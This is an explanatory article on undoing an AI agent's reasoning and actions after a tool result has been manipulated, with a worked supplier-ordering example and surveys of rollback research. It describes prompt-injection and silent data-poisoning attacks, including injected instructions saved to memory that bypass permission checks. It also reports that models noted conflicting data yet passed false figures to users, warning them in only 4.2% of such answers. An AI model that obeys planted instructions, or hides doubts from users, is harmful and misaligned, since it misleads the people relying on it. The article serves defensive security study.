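# Rolling back an AI agent's reasoning after a manipulated intermediate result

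## How one manipulated result spreads through an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so it can call tools and act on the results. Agents write and test code, search the web and place orders, often over hundreds of steps, and each step builds on what earlier steps produced. An attacker who alters one intermediate result can therefore change everything that follows it. People who notice the bad outcome can often undo it, by refunding a payment or reverting a file. But the calculations, notes and stored records that led to the outcome remain, and the agent keeps working from them. Rolling back the agent's reasoning would mean dealing with that material too, and nobody yet has a general method for doing so.

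### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model only takes in text and produces more text. Separate software, called the harness, builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps its records.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to run a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer prompt. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. When the user replies,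 the harness sends the model the new message along with the earlier conversation, including the tool calls. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results in one task.

Codex makes every request self-contained, so the model has access to step 3 at step 40 only because the harness sends the text of step 3 again. A tool result that the agent fetched once is therefore an input to every later decision for as long as it stays in the prompt.

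The manipulated result may not stay in the agent's context for ever, because a model can take in only so much text at a time. Harnesses can make room by compaction, which replaces a long transcript with a shorter summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model summarises its own history and then continues from the summary and the five files it accessed most recently. Anthropic also offers developers a lighter method called tool-result clearing, which drops old tool results and keeps only a record that each call happened.

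Neither clearing nor compaction is a defence against a bad result. Clearing removes the text that a tool returned, but not the sentences the model wrote after reading it. With compaction, "the summary includes the injection," as Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an essay on Schneier on Security.

### Where an agent keeps its state

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, divide an agent's state into four stores: the working context (the current prompt and the server's cached computations on it), the session history, persistent memory, and the environment the agent acts on. They treat handing work to a sub-agent as a transfer between contexts. A slightly finer division, into seven places to check, helps with rollback because different software controls the different pieces.

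A manipulated result spreads most obviously through the transcript, which holds the user's messages, the model's replies, the tool calls and the tool results. The harness usually keeps a complete copy of the transcript outside the prompt, and some harnesses can load old turns back into the prompt on demand, so a result that has dropped out can return.

Many models also write private reasoning before they answer, and harnesses differ in what they do with it afterwards. According to *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), the default chat templates discard the reasoning between turns and keep only the reply. Bolin writes that Codex, within its loop, sends the reasoning back to the server with later requests, in encrypted form with a short readable summary. An operator searching that reasoning for a bad figure can therefore read only the summary.

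Notes and files are whatever the agent writes to disk while it works, such as a to-do list or a NOTES.md file. They stay outside the prompt until something loads them. *Memorix* (2026) distinguishes rule files, which the harness loads into the prompt in full before the loop starts, from ordinary workspace files, which enter the prompt only when the agent opens them.

Long-term memory carries information from one task to the next. Some systems search past entries at run time and insert the fragments most similar to the current task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that an agent with a corrupt entry in its memory can act on a flawed premise long after the original source is gone.

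A manipulated result can also spread through messages to sub-agents. A main agent can hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which works in its own prompt and reports back. A mistake in the brief therefore ends up in both agents' transcripts. Anthropic describes sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The survey *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) notes that one malicious page can affect agents that never read it, through the summaries, extracted data and subtasks they receive.

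The KV cache stores the model's internal computations on text it has already processed, so the server doesn't have to process that text again. Codex relies heavily on this cache. The server can reuse it only for an exact match, so Codex's harness is designed to begin each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one. The serving software determines whether cached computations can remain after the text they came from is removed.

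Finally, the manipulated result can affect the outside world, which *Planarian* (2026) divides into local machine state (files and running processes) and the state of external network services. Orders, payments and sent emails belong to the external part, where the agent's operator typically has the least control.

### Planted instructions and false data

An attacker who controls something the agent reads can plant text in it that the model treats as a command. This is called prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the user's inbox and forward them. The attack is possible because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, and as Schneier and Raghavan point out, no mechanism exists to mark which tokens have authority. Injected text can also spread from one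 data store to another. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read a single manipulated product page, saved the injected instructions to memory and later recalled them on other websites, where they bypassed permission checks.

The attacker can also change a fact without adding any instructions. The agent then pursues its user's goal competently but gets the wrong answer. Tao and Yin (2026) call this silent tool poisoning in *When Tools Silently Lie*. In their opening example, a user asks which store had the highest revenue. The data tool runs without error and returns the right amount, $450,000, but the wrong store's name. Checking that the amount is positive or in a sensible range would not catch the error. They tested agents built on three common frameworks on 118 data-analysis tasks. The agents succeeded on 92% to 99% of tasks with unaltered tool results, and such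 alterations lowered their success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points.

In a larger study, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models adopt false data. They gave 14 models a web search, a sub-agent that summarised documents and a program that ran calculations, and changed only the part of each result that mattered to the answer. When the change was plausible (for instance, a former German chancellor in place of the current one), the models carried it into their final answer 68.0% of the time for search, 40.1% for the sub-agent and 35.5% for calculations. On a subset of the search questions, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) did so about half the time.

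People give agents tools so that they can learn things they don't know, so an agent that adopts a false search result about an obscure fact has not obviously done anything wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated the rate separately for questions that a model had answered correctly without any tool. Even on these questions, the false search result replaced the right answer 56.4% of the time on average.

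A more suspicious model might partly solve this, but suspicion was often already present when models adopted false content. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues tested mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of the calculation runs where they went on to report the false number. Across all the search and calculation runs in which a model adopted false content, only 4.2% of final answers warned the user. An instruction to verify conflicting results reduced adoption in search only from 75.4% to 70.0% across six models.

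### An order for 10,000 parts

Purchasing is a natural place for false data, and researchers already test agents on purchasing tasks. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run simulated online stores for a year, buying stock from suppliers, about a quarter of whom turn fraudulent. The model that earned the most, GPT-5.6 Sol, turned ¥100,000 into ¥1,431,425 but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. A year of trading is too much to follow by hand, so this section uses a much smaller invented case.

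A user asks an agent to order 10,000 parts at the lowest total cost. Three suppliers, A, B and C, sell the part, and each defective part costs the buyer $30. If a supplier's list price is $p$ and its defect rate is $d$, the total cost per part is

$$T = p + 30d.$$

List prices are in a catalogue, but defect rates are in the suppliers' data sheets, which the agent has to open one at a time. To save work, it opens a sheet only if the supplier's list price is below the lowest total found so far. Defects can only add to the cost, so a supplier whose list price is above that total cannot beat it. If the data hasn't been manipulated, the agent will never skip the cheapest supplier.

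An attacker has altered B's sheet. It gives a defect rate of 0.8%, and the truth is 8%.

| Supplier | List price | Best total so far | Defect rate in the sheet | Total the agent computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10.00 | none | 1% | $10.30 |
| B | $9.60 | $10.30 | 0.8% (altered) | $9.84 |
| C | $9.90 | $9.84 | sheet not opened | none |

With the true rate, B comes to $9.60 + $2.40 = $12.00, which is worse than A. With the false rate, B comes to $9.84, the new best total. C's list price of $9.90 is higher, so the agent doesn't open C's sheet. In the clean run, the one that would have happened without the manipulated result, the best total after B is still $10.30, so the agent opens C's sheet.

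The agent then writes "B is reliable and cheapest" to its long-term memory, looks up the delivery address, has a sub-agent draft terms for a contract with B, and places the order. It expects 80 defective parts and a total cost of $98,400, including defects. The order will actually have about 800 defective parts and cost $120,000, which is $17,000 more than even supplier A would have cost.

One altered figure has now produced several different things. Some, like the $9.84, are visibly calculated from it. The memory entry is harder to trace because it contains neither the number nor any mention of the data sheet, so a later reader cannot tell that "reliable" rests on one document from the supplier itself. This kind of loss is common in memory software. Shah and Kathrotia report that, in tests of systems that merge old memory entries, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model produced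 a merged entry that kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had put on it.

The unopened sheet is odder still, because the false figure caused an omission rather than a wrong statement, and the transcript contains nothing about C's defects. The delivery address doesn't depend on the altered sheet, even though the agent looked it up after reading that sheet, because the address would be the same whichever supplier won.

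### What cancelling the order leaves behind

Suppose the buyer cancels the order before B ships anything, and gets a full refund. This is an output-level undo, which reverses what the agent delivered or did but leaves its transcript, notes and memory unchanged.

| Store | Contents after the order | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside world | The order; B's altered data sheet | No order; the altered sheet is still there |
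| Transcript | The 0.8% figure, the $9.84 total, the decision to skip C, the delivery address | Unchanged, except perhaps for a note of the cancellation |
| Private reasoning | The comparison that B won | Unchanged, if the harness keeps reasoning |
| Notes and files | Any saved copy of the comparison or the draft terms | Unchanged |
| Long-term memory | "B is reliable and cheapest" | Unchanged |
| Messages to sub-agents | A brief that names B as the supplier, and the terms that came back | Unchanged |
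| KV cache | Computations on the text above | Unchanged until the server discards them |

The user then asks again for 10,000 parts at the lowest total cost. If the request comes in the same conversation, the harness sends the old transcript with it. That transcript contains a finished comparison in which B costs $9.84, A costs $10.30 and C has been ruled out. Telling the agent only that the order was cancelled gives it no information about defects. The agent could therefore order from B again without making any mistake in its reasoning, because its arithmetic is right, its shortcut is sound and B is the correct choice given what is in the transcript. Experiments would be needed to show how strongly real agents rely on such leftover results.

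Starting a new conversation removes the transcript from the prompt but not the memory entry. The harness retrieves "B is reliable and cheapest", which matches the new request almost word for word, and the agent may now skip the comparison entirely. In the simulated stores of Fan and colleagues, a note can easily remain after its evidence is gone. Their harness starts deleting the oldest parts of the transcript once the prompt passes 120,000 tokens, but this doesn't affect the memory notes, up to 20 of which are kept in separate storage. A capable agent has good reason to use those notes for lasting knowledge about suppliers. This usually helps, but in this case it preserves a conclusion based on the manipulated result.

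Suppose the operator erases both the transcript and the memory entry. The agent starts over, opens A's sheet, then B's, and reads 0.8% again. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) call the general case persistent read drift. The agent has changed nothing in the world, but whatever misled it is still in place, so running it again from an earlier point exposes it to the same trigger. When Tao and Yin corrupted only the first reading in their experiments, an ordinary second attempt recovered many of the right answers. Agents that checked their results could still end up with the wrong answer when later readings were corrupted too, because the check also returned bad evidence. The false figure in B's sheet persists until somebody corrects it, so after every fresh start the agent arrives at $9.84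 again, passes over supplier C and places another order with B.

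## What a rollback of reasoning would have to achieve

A rollback succeeds if it leaves the agent where it would have been without the manipulation. In the clean run of the supplier example, the agent opens C's data sheet and finds a defect rate of 1%. C's total cost is therefore $9.90 + $0.30 = $10.20 per part, less than A's $10.30, so the agent orders from C.

Once an operator learns that someone altered B's sheet, the agent has to go back and open C's sheet, which it skipped. If the operator only struck out B and took the runner-up in the transcript, they would choose A, which costs $103,000 for 10,000 parts. C would have cost $102,000, but that price was never in the transcript, so deleting B can't reveal it.

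The consequences of the manipulated result, called its descendants, are everything in the agent's state or the outside world that would have been different in the clean run. The $9.84 total, the memory entry, the order and C's missing defect rate are descendants, but the delivery address is not. Residue is any descendant that remains after a rollback the operator believes to be complete.

### Three standards, from weak to strong

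The weakest standard requires only that the bad effect be undone. Cancelling an order and getting a full refund meets it, even if the agent places the same order again the next day.

A stronger standard requires all of the agent's later actions to match those of the clean run. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a difference in the wording of a status update doesn't matter. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) limits the comparison to "protected effects", the consequential actions that an application is set up to guard, such as the choice of who receives a confidential file. For a purchasing agent, these would include orders, payments and signed contracts.

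The strongest standard applies to the agent's state, meaning everything it works from. After the rollback, that state must be the same as it would have been in the clean run, even if no one can see a difference in the agent's behaviour.

Researchers who study how to delete personal data from AI assistants already use a comparison like this. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) tests ways of removing one record from the internal memory of Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters. It compares each edited memory with a "never-stored reference", the memory of a run that never processed the record. Even when the model stopped stating the deleted record, an evaluator who knew the candidate answers could still detect its influence, and the internal memory could still differ from the reference. Checkpoint replay, which returns to an earlier saved memory and processes the remaining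 text again, matched the reference in all 80 test contexts.

Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, found a similar gap in a modified version of Google's Gemma 3. His method records which memory rows belong to each exchange in a conversation, and deletes an exchange by excluding its rows. The model then disclosed fewer deleted answers than when he told it to forget. But an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the record. Ramesh points out that a deleted exchange may already have influenced the remaining rows. An agent's written records have the same weakness. If an operator deletes every line of B's data sheet, "B is reliable and cheapest" still remains in long-term memory.

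### Why equal state guarantees equal effects

Zhang and Yang give exact definitions of the two stronger standards. They consider an application that rejects part of an agent's work and removes it from the transcript. Call the transcript without the rejected part $L^*$. The model doesn't work from the transcript directly, but from the computations in its KV cache. Let $K'$ be the cache after the rollback, and let $\kappa(L^*)$ be the cache the model would produce by reading $L^*$ from scratch. The state-level standard, which they call attended-state rollback integrity, is

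$$K' \equiv \kappa(L^*).$$

For the effect-level standard, let $f(K, x)$ be the protected effect that results when a model with cache $K$ receives input $x$. The rollback is consistent at the level of effects if

$$f(K', x) = f(\kappa(L^*), x)$$

for every input $x$ at which the agent makes a protected decision.

The first condition implies the second because the effect depends only on the state and the input. This argument requires no knowledge of how the model reasons, and it covers decisions nobody has thought to test.

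The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent can have the same effects as a clean agent while its state differs. In Zhang and Yang's experiments on the KV cache, three of seven models sent the file to the authorised recipient in every test, although their caches still contained the rejected text. This shows only that the effects matched on the decisions tested. But an agent that sends every file to the finance desk, regardless of what it has read, will match the clean agent on every decision, whatever its state. Less extreme cases are common. An agent with "B is reliable and cheapest" in its memory will behave like the clean agent as long as its user asks only about travel bookings.

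Even if the effects match, the state still matters, according to Zhang and Yang, because a model's resistance is "a behavioral margin that can erode with the next prompt or fine-tune". An operator with access to the state can also check it directly, whereas a single wrong effect shows that a rollback failed but no finite number of correct effects shows that it worked.

Still, not everything the operator owns should match the clean run exactly, because the operator will want to keep a record of the attack, which the clean run doesn't contain. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that update their own memory and skills, recommend quarantining bad state and recording what came from it before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence. A rollback should therefore leave a clean state in everything the agent reads from,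 with the incident record kept somewhere else.

Zhang and Yang's definition covers one session's transcript and cache. A rollback of reasoning needs a wider definition, which their paper doesn't give, that also covers the agent's other stores and the outside world. Under this wider definition, the operator can no longer compute the whole clean state. The procedure $\kappa$ computes the clean cache from a text the operator already has, but nobody can compute what supplier B would have done this week if it had never received the order.

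They prove that a tool that restores the transcript perfectly achieves state-level integrity only if the serving software also rebuilds the cache from that transcript. This result also applies to the wider definition. An agent's memory, files and sub-agents usually run on separate software too, so each has to take part in the rollback.

### When the agent behaves randomly

Zhang and Yang's definitions assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token and so produces one fixed outcome per case. Deployed agents usually sample their tokens at random, so there are many possible clean runs. In a hundred of them, the agent might order from C 97 times and from A three times, through ordinary slips. A restored agent that orders from A may therefore have kept no trace of the manipulation.

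The natural extension, which goes beyond the published definition, is to compare probabilities. For every series of later inputs $x$ and every set $A$ of protected actions, a complete rollback would satisfy

$$P_{\text{restored}}(A \mid x) = P_{\text{clean}}(A \mid x).$$

These probabilities include the randomness in how each agent reached its present state and in what it does next. The largest difference between the two agents' probabilities over all sets $A$, called the total variation distance, measures how far the rollback fell short. If the clean agent never orders from B and the restored agent does so in 20% of runs, the distance is at least 0.2.

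The relationship between state and effects still holds after this change. If the distribution of restored states is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the distribution of clean states, the distributions of later actions are also within $\varepsilon$, because acting on a state can't increase the distance. This distance is between probability distributions, so it can be large even when the transcripts look almost identical. A transcript with "0.8%" where the clean one has "8%" differs by only two characters, but if the clean run never produces it, the distance between the states is 1, the maximum, and the bound rules nothing out.

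Randomness also means that behavioural tests need many runs. Suppose the restored agent still orders from B in 1% of runs. The chance of seeing no such order in $n$ independent runs is $0.99^n$, so a tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Those runs test only a single request, and residue may only matter for requests the tester didn't try.

### The true value or no value

The condition "had the manipulated result never arrived" is ambiguous, because the agent might then have read the true defect rate or nothing at all.

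Zhang and Yang's baseline is a transcript without the rejected material, so "clean" in their definition means that the value is absent. Ramesh likewise compares his edited memory with a run on the conversation without the deleted exchange. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* treats deleting and correcting a record as separate operations, and tests twelve corrections as well as deletions.

In the supplier example, the agent orders from C under both readings. With the true 8%, B is too expensive, and with no rate, A's $10.30 remains the best total and the agent opens C's sheet. But suppose B's true defect rate had been 1.5%. B's total would then be $9.60 + $0.45 = $10.05, the lowest of the three. In the clean run with the true value, the agent would order from B, the same order the operator has just cancelled. In the clean run without a value, it would order from C, and the buyer would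 pay $1,500 more.

The true value is the better standard when somebody knows it. Often nobody does, since an operator can discover that a figure is false without learning the right one. Removing the figure is always possible, but it can favor a rival, which could get B excluded from the comparison by tampering with B's sheet clumsily enough for the buyer to notice. "No value" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the agent never asked for the sheet or that it asked and got an error. In the second case, the agent has a reason to look for another source or to tell the user that B's quality is unknown.

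The true value is easier to define for prompt injection than for false data. If an attacker has added a command to an otherwise legitimate web page, the true value is the page without the command. With false data, someone has to choose what the clean value would have been, so anyone who claims a successful rollback should state which clean run they mean. Where the truth is unknown, marking the value as unknown is safer than deleting it silently, because the agent can then tell that something is missing.

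### Internal state, workflow and external effects

An agent's state is stored in different places, and an operator has much more control over some than others. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that carry state from one task to the next, distinguishes three operations that the literature calls rollback.

| Kind of rollback | What it reverses | In the supplier example |
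|---|---|---|
| Internal state | A stored fact, or a decision about how to merge memories | Remove "B is reliable and cheapest" |
| Workflow | A task of several steps that is partly done | Withdraw the draft terms with B and return to the comparison |
| External effects | Something the agent has already done to the outside world | Cancel the order and recover the payment |

The operator can hope to reach the clean state exactly only for the first kind, and for the parts of a workflow that haven't left the operator's own systems. For external effects, the operator can at best come close. After a refund, the buyer has the same amount of money as in the clean run, but the bank statement has two extra lines and B has learned what the buyer was shopping for. Ding and colleagues note that no internal mechanism can repair an irreversible effect.

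The three also have to agree with one another. If the operator restores the agent's memory to a point before the order but leaves the order in place, the agent's internal state is clean but doesn't match the world, because the agent no longer has any record of having bought 10,000 parts.

### How often researchers build and measure rollback

Of the 435 works on persistent agents that Ding and colleagues coded, 27 (6%) expose any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored state and 200 with writing it.

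They started from 97 works and added 338 more in fifteen rounds of searching sources that included Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology, a library of language-technology papers. Most of the corpus dates from January 2023 to June 2026. They then labelled each work with all the stages it addresses in the life of stored state, from observation to rollback. Eight of the rounds targeted rollback and related subjects such as deletion and permissions, so the low figure isn't a result of looking only at mainstream work on agent memory.

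Ding and colleagues call their count of 27 an estimate with a margin of several works, because a second coder independently relabelled 236 of the works and the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as rollback. The count combines all three kinds of rollback, so it overstates how many works can reverse an external effect. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would still be far below the number for retrieval. The share of works with rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026, and the corpus does not include the newest papers on the subject, such as Zhang and Yang's.

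Measurement of recovery is even less developed. Ding and colleagues found no work in their survey corpus that reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it requires. Database engineers have long set targets for how quickly a system must recover and how much recent data it may lose. In their search, Ding and colleagues found no equivalent targets for agents and no agreed definition of a "recovered" agent.

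The survey does describe two partial measures. MEMPROBE audits an agent's long-term memory after an interaction and treats a recoverable memory state as separate from success at the task. MTTR-A adapts an old reliability measure, mean time to recovery, to record how long groups of agents take to detect drift in their reasoning and recover from it. Neither, as the survey describes it, compares the agent with a clean run. This matters a great deal when the data is false. The purchasing agent's arithmetic was right throughout, so its reasoning never drifted, and a measure designed to detect incoherent reasoning could find nothing to recover from.

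*EvoUndo* (2026), a more recent paper, measures recoverability in agents that modify their own harness. Across 600 tasks, 478 modifications improved the agent's abilities, but 197 of these (41%) had defects in recovery. Repair procedures limited to the paper's basic representation of a change fixed none of the 197, while a procedure using a different representation fixed 180. A change can evidently improve an agent without being reliably reversible, and whether it can be repaired depends heavily on what the harness can represent about it.

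Ding and colleagues propose testing rollback by corrupting an agent's state, for instance with poisoned memories, stale facts or half-finished writes. The tester would then record how often recovery succeeds, how much state it loses, and how much time and computing it takes. Because the tester planted the corruption, they can also run the same agent without it, which an operator dealing with a real attack usually cannot do. That clean run could serve as the missing definition of "recovered".

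### Completeness covers only what someone found

An operator without a clean run to compare against has to work from a list of affected items. Chen and colleagues argue that this limits what anyone can claim. They distinguish between blocking a bad action, repairing the object that caused it, and repairing that object's descendants, and they find little published evidence on the last. They also note that a recovery is harder to prove than an attack, because one successful path demonstrates an attack, while a recovery has to deal with every place where the bad influence could become active again.

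They conclude that completeness can be measured only over the known descendants of the manipulated result. The operator finds these through the stores they can open, records of what the agent derived from what, and traces of what it used. If $F$ is the set of descendants found, $R$ the set repaired and $D$ the set that really exists, the operator can report $|R|/|F|$ but not $|R|/|D|$, the ratio that matters, because nobody knows $D$.

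Suppose the operator in the supplier example cancels the order and then searches the agent's records for "0.8%" and "9.84". The search finds the text of B's sheet, the total computed from it and the comparison that ruled out C. The operator corrects all three. Including the order, the operator has repaired all four descendants found, a score of 100%. But the search misses the memory entry, the sub-agent's draft terms and the missing defect rate for C because they contain neither number, so the score across all seven descendants is 57%.

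Better searching would catch the memory entry and the draft terms. The missing defect rate is harder to catch because there is no text to find. The only clue is the agent's decision to skip C's sheet, and that helps only if the harness recorded the reason and someone follows it up. Here, a search by origin can also give a different result from the clean-run definition. The surveyed recovery work looks for things derived from the bad object, such as summaries, skills and cached plans. The clean-run definition also covers things that should exist but don't, and it excludes anything that came after the bad object but would have been the same without it.

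Data deletion has the same limit. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) tests models that look facts up in an external store instead of keeping them in their parameters. With the lookup switched off, the model almost never returned a deleted answer, so the deletion had worked inside the model. In the external store, the deletion was only as complete as the list of aliases and paraphrases used for it, and one variant left a residual of 13.6%.

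Chen and colleagues therefore want anyone claiming recovery to state which descendants the operator repaired and tested, which ones the operator still cannot reach, and what uncertainty prevents a broader guarantee. For the cancelled order, the person making the claim might list the corrected transcript and the deleted memory entry, and mention that nobody has checked the sub-agent's files. They should also report that C's data sheet is still unopened.

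## The case for reversing the agent's outputs and actions

In the supplier example, the false total of $9.84 did the buyer no harm until the agent placed an order based on it. An operator who cancels the order in time avoids the loss, whatever the transcript still contains. People who favour reversing effects would therefore log what the agent does to the outside world, undo the bad actions and tell the agent what went wrong.

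An agent's external effects are often far fewer than its steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Of its 98 actions over 22 minutes, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent, and an operator can check two changes by hand. External effects also have definite states. An order is either open or cancelled, but it is hard to tell whether a paragraph of reasoning still reflects a false number.

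Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument in *GoEX*. At the time, people usually checked a model's proposed code or action before running it. Patil and colleagues argued that people can often judge the result much more easily than the proposal, because code is notoriously hard to read. They proposed post-facto validation, in which the action runs first and a person then checks the outcome. To limit the risk, they added an undo function and "damage confinement", which restricts what the agent can do when an action can't be undone. For example, a user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address, but not give it access to their bank.

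The operator may not have to repair the agent's reasoning piece by piece either, because a capable model can redo it. Suppose the operator cancels the order with B and tells the agent that someone altered B's data sheet and that the true defect rate is 8%. The agent recalculates B's total, opens C's sheet, which it had skipped, and orders from C, as in the clean run. A single message is enough to correct even the decision to skip C's sheet, and the agent still has the delivery address. An operator can send such a message to any agent, including one whose model and KV cache are on another company's servers.

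### What NIST asked, and who answered

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* in January 2026. In question 4(b), NIST asks how far people already use "undoes, rollbacks, or negations for unwanted actions or trajectories". It lists 4(b) among nine questions that respondents with limited time should answer first.

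NIST defines a trajectory as a sequence of actions, which leaves out the tool results and model outputs between them. Question 4(b) is in a group about the environments in which agents act, and the request covers agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". A respondent could therefore answer the question fully without mentioning an agent's notes or memory.

*Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute roundup by Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), counts more than 80 substantive replies. The filers that addressed question 4(b) include OpenAI, Hugging Face, Palantir, CrowdStrike, Lockheed Martin, Docusign and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The roundup lists which questions each filing addressed, not how the filer answered 4(b), but it names runtime monitoring with rollback among the most repeated requests overall. Elastic, for example,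 proposed a security centre that would learn how agents normally behave, isolate suspicious ones and roll back before the damage spreads.

These requests show demand for rollback, but not that anyone has it working. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, several filers also warned that standards for logging and observing agents are underdeveloped. This is a particular problem for rollback because an operator can reverse only logged actions.

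### Compensating actions in reverse order

The best-known method for undoing a series of actions comes from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a way to manage a long job made up of smaller transactions. The designer pairs each action $T_i$ with a compensating action $C_i$ that offsets it, such as a refund for a payment. If the job fails after $k$ actions, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

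$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_k, C_k, \ldots, C_2, C_1.$$

The order of reversal matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If the purchasing agent has ordered parts and then booked a lorry to collect them, it should cancel the lorry first, while the parts order that the booking refers to still exists.

Restate's *Rollback on Failures*, a documentation page from a company that makes software for running workflows reliably, applies the method to an AI agent that books travel. Each booking tool adds its cancellation to an undo list and then makes the booking. If a later step fails permanently, say because no car of the requested type is available, the software runs the cancellations in reverse order and then reports the error. Because the cancellation goes on the list first, a failure during the booking can't leave a reservation with no matching undo step. Some cancellations will therefore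 have nothing to cancel. Restate advises developers to allow for this and to make every cancellation safe to repeat.

A manipulated result is harder to handle than a failed booking because it doesn't cause an error. The order with supplier B goes through and the run ends normally. In Restate's example, the undo list exists only during the run. To cancel the order the next day, the operator needs a list that outlasts the run and a way to start the compensating actions by hand.

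SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025, adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents that plan together. According to *Planarian*'s comparison of earlier systems, SagaLLM can reverse changes to remote services and keeps the agent's context consistent with its environment. But it doesn't cover local files or running processes, and its rollback is partial because it can't return the environment to an arbitrary earlier state.

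### Snapshots before destructive actions

Some compensating actions need information that the original action destroys. Software can restore a deleted file only if it kept a copy. Patil and colleagues suggest this for email accounts, which an agent's software controls much less than it would its own database. The software saves a local copy of an email before deleting it so that it can restore the email later.

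*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) makes such copies a general rule. Before an agent overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, a component called Chronicle saves the file's full contents, its metadata and a link to the action that prompted the snapshot. By default, Chronicle limits storage to 100 snapshots and 30 days. The agent can't alter the snapshots, and the user can restore one with a command.

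Fokou's tests concern a different component, which blocks harmful actions before they run. It stopped 277 of 280 attacks (98.9%) and none of 50 legitimate actions. The tests also measured delay, but not how well Chronicle restores a damaged system. Blocking would probably not have helped the buyer in the supplier example. The language model that judges doubtful actions is given the action and its contents but not the conversation or the task, and an order for 10,000 parts looks normal. An operator would need a way to reverse the order.

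Companies have begun to sell tools for undoing agents' actions. Rubrik, which helps businesses recover from ransomware and operational errors, announced one called Agent Rewind in *When AI Agents Go Awry* (2025). It records an agent's actions, traces them back to the prompt that started them and lets the user return the affected data or application to a recent recovery point. In one scenario from the announcement, an agent that prepares sales quotes changes a field and breaks the link between a deal and the customer's account, without triggering any alert. At the time, Rubrik offered a waitlist for the product but no test results.

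In the supplier example, a trail back to the prompt would end at a reasonable request for cheap parts. The operator would also need a record of which data sheets the agent had read.

### Holding actions until the task is settled

An operator can't unsend an email, but software can delay sending it until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) describes software that combines such delays with compensating actions. The software sits between the agent and its tools and handles each action according to how reversible it is.

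| Kind of action | When it takes effect | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a hotel reservation | Immediately | Atomix runs a compensating action |
| Easy to postpone, such as writing a local file | When the task is settled | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email | When the task is settled | Atomix discards it |

Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails the traveller a confirmation. The reservations go through at once, but Atomix holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. When every call has finished, the software that runs the agent seals the transaction so that nothing more can join it. Atomix then either commits the transaction, which releases the email, or aborts it, which discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

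The rule for committing is there to prevent conflicts between agents that work on the same things at once. Each resource $r$, such as a customer's order, has a counter called its frontier. The software advances the counter to a given time only when all earlier work on that resource has finished. Let $R(T)$ be the resources that transaction $T$ reads or changes, and $e(T)$ the latest timestamp among those reads and changes. The transaction can commit only when

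$$\text{frontier}(r) \geq e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in R(T).$$

This rule concerns timing and can't detect false data, so an order based on B's altered sheet would still satisfy it. Developers can add a check just before the commit, such as comparing B's defect rate with a second source, but Mohammadi and colleagues leave it to developers to decide what to check.

To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 carry out 30 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop, and made tool calls fail at random 30% of the time. The agent completed 57% of tasks without leaving stray effects when it used Atomix, 53% when it replayed from a checkpoint, and between 0% and 7% with six other methods, including sagas. With so few tasks, the difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay is not meaningful.

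A second experiment separated the two more clearly. A task that included sending an email failed 100 times in each of five ways, such as a timeout or a tool error. Since the task had failed, any email that went out was a mistake.

| Method | Mistaken emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
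| Atomix | 0 |

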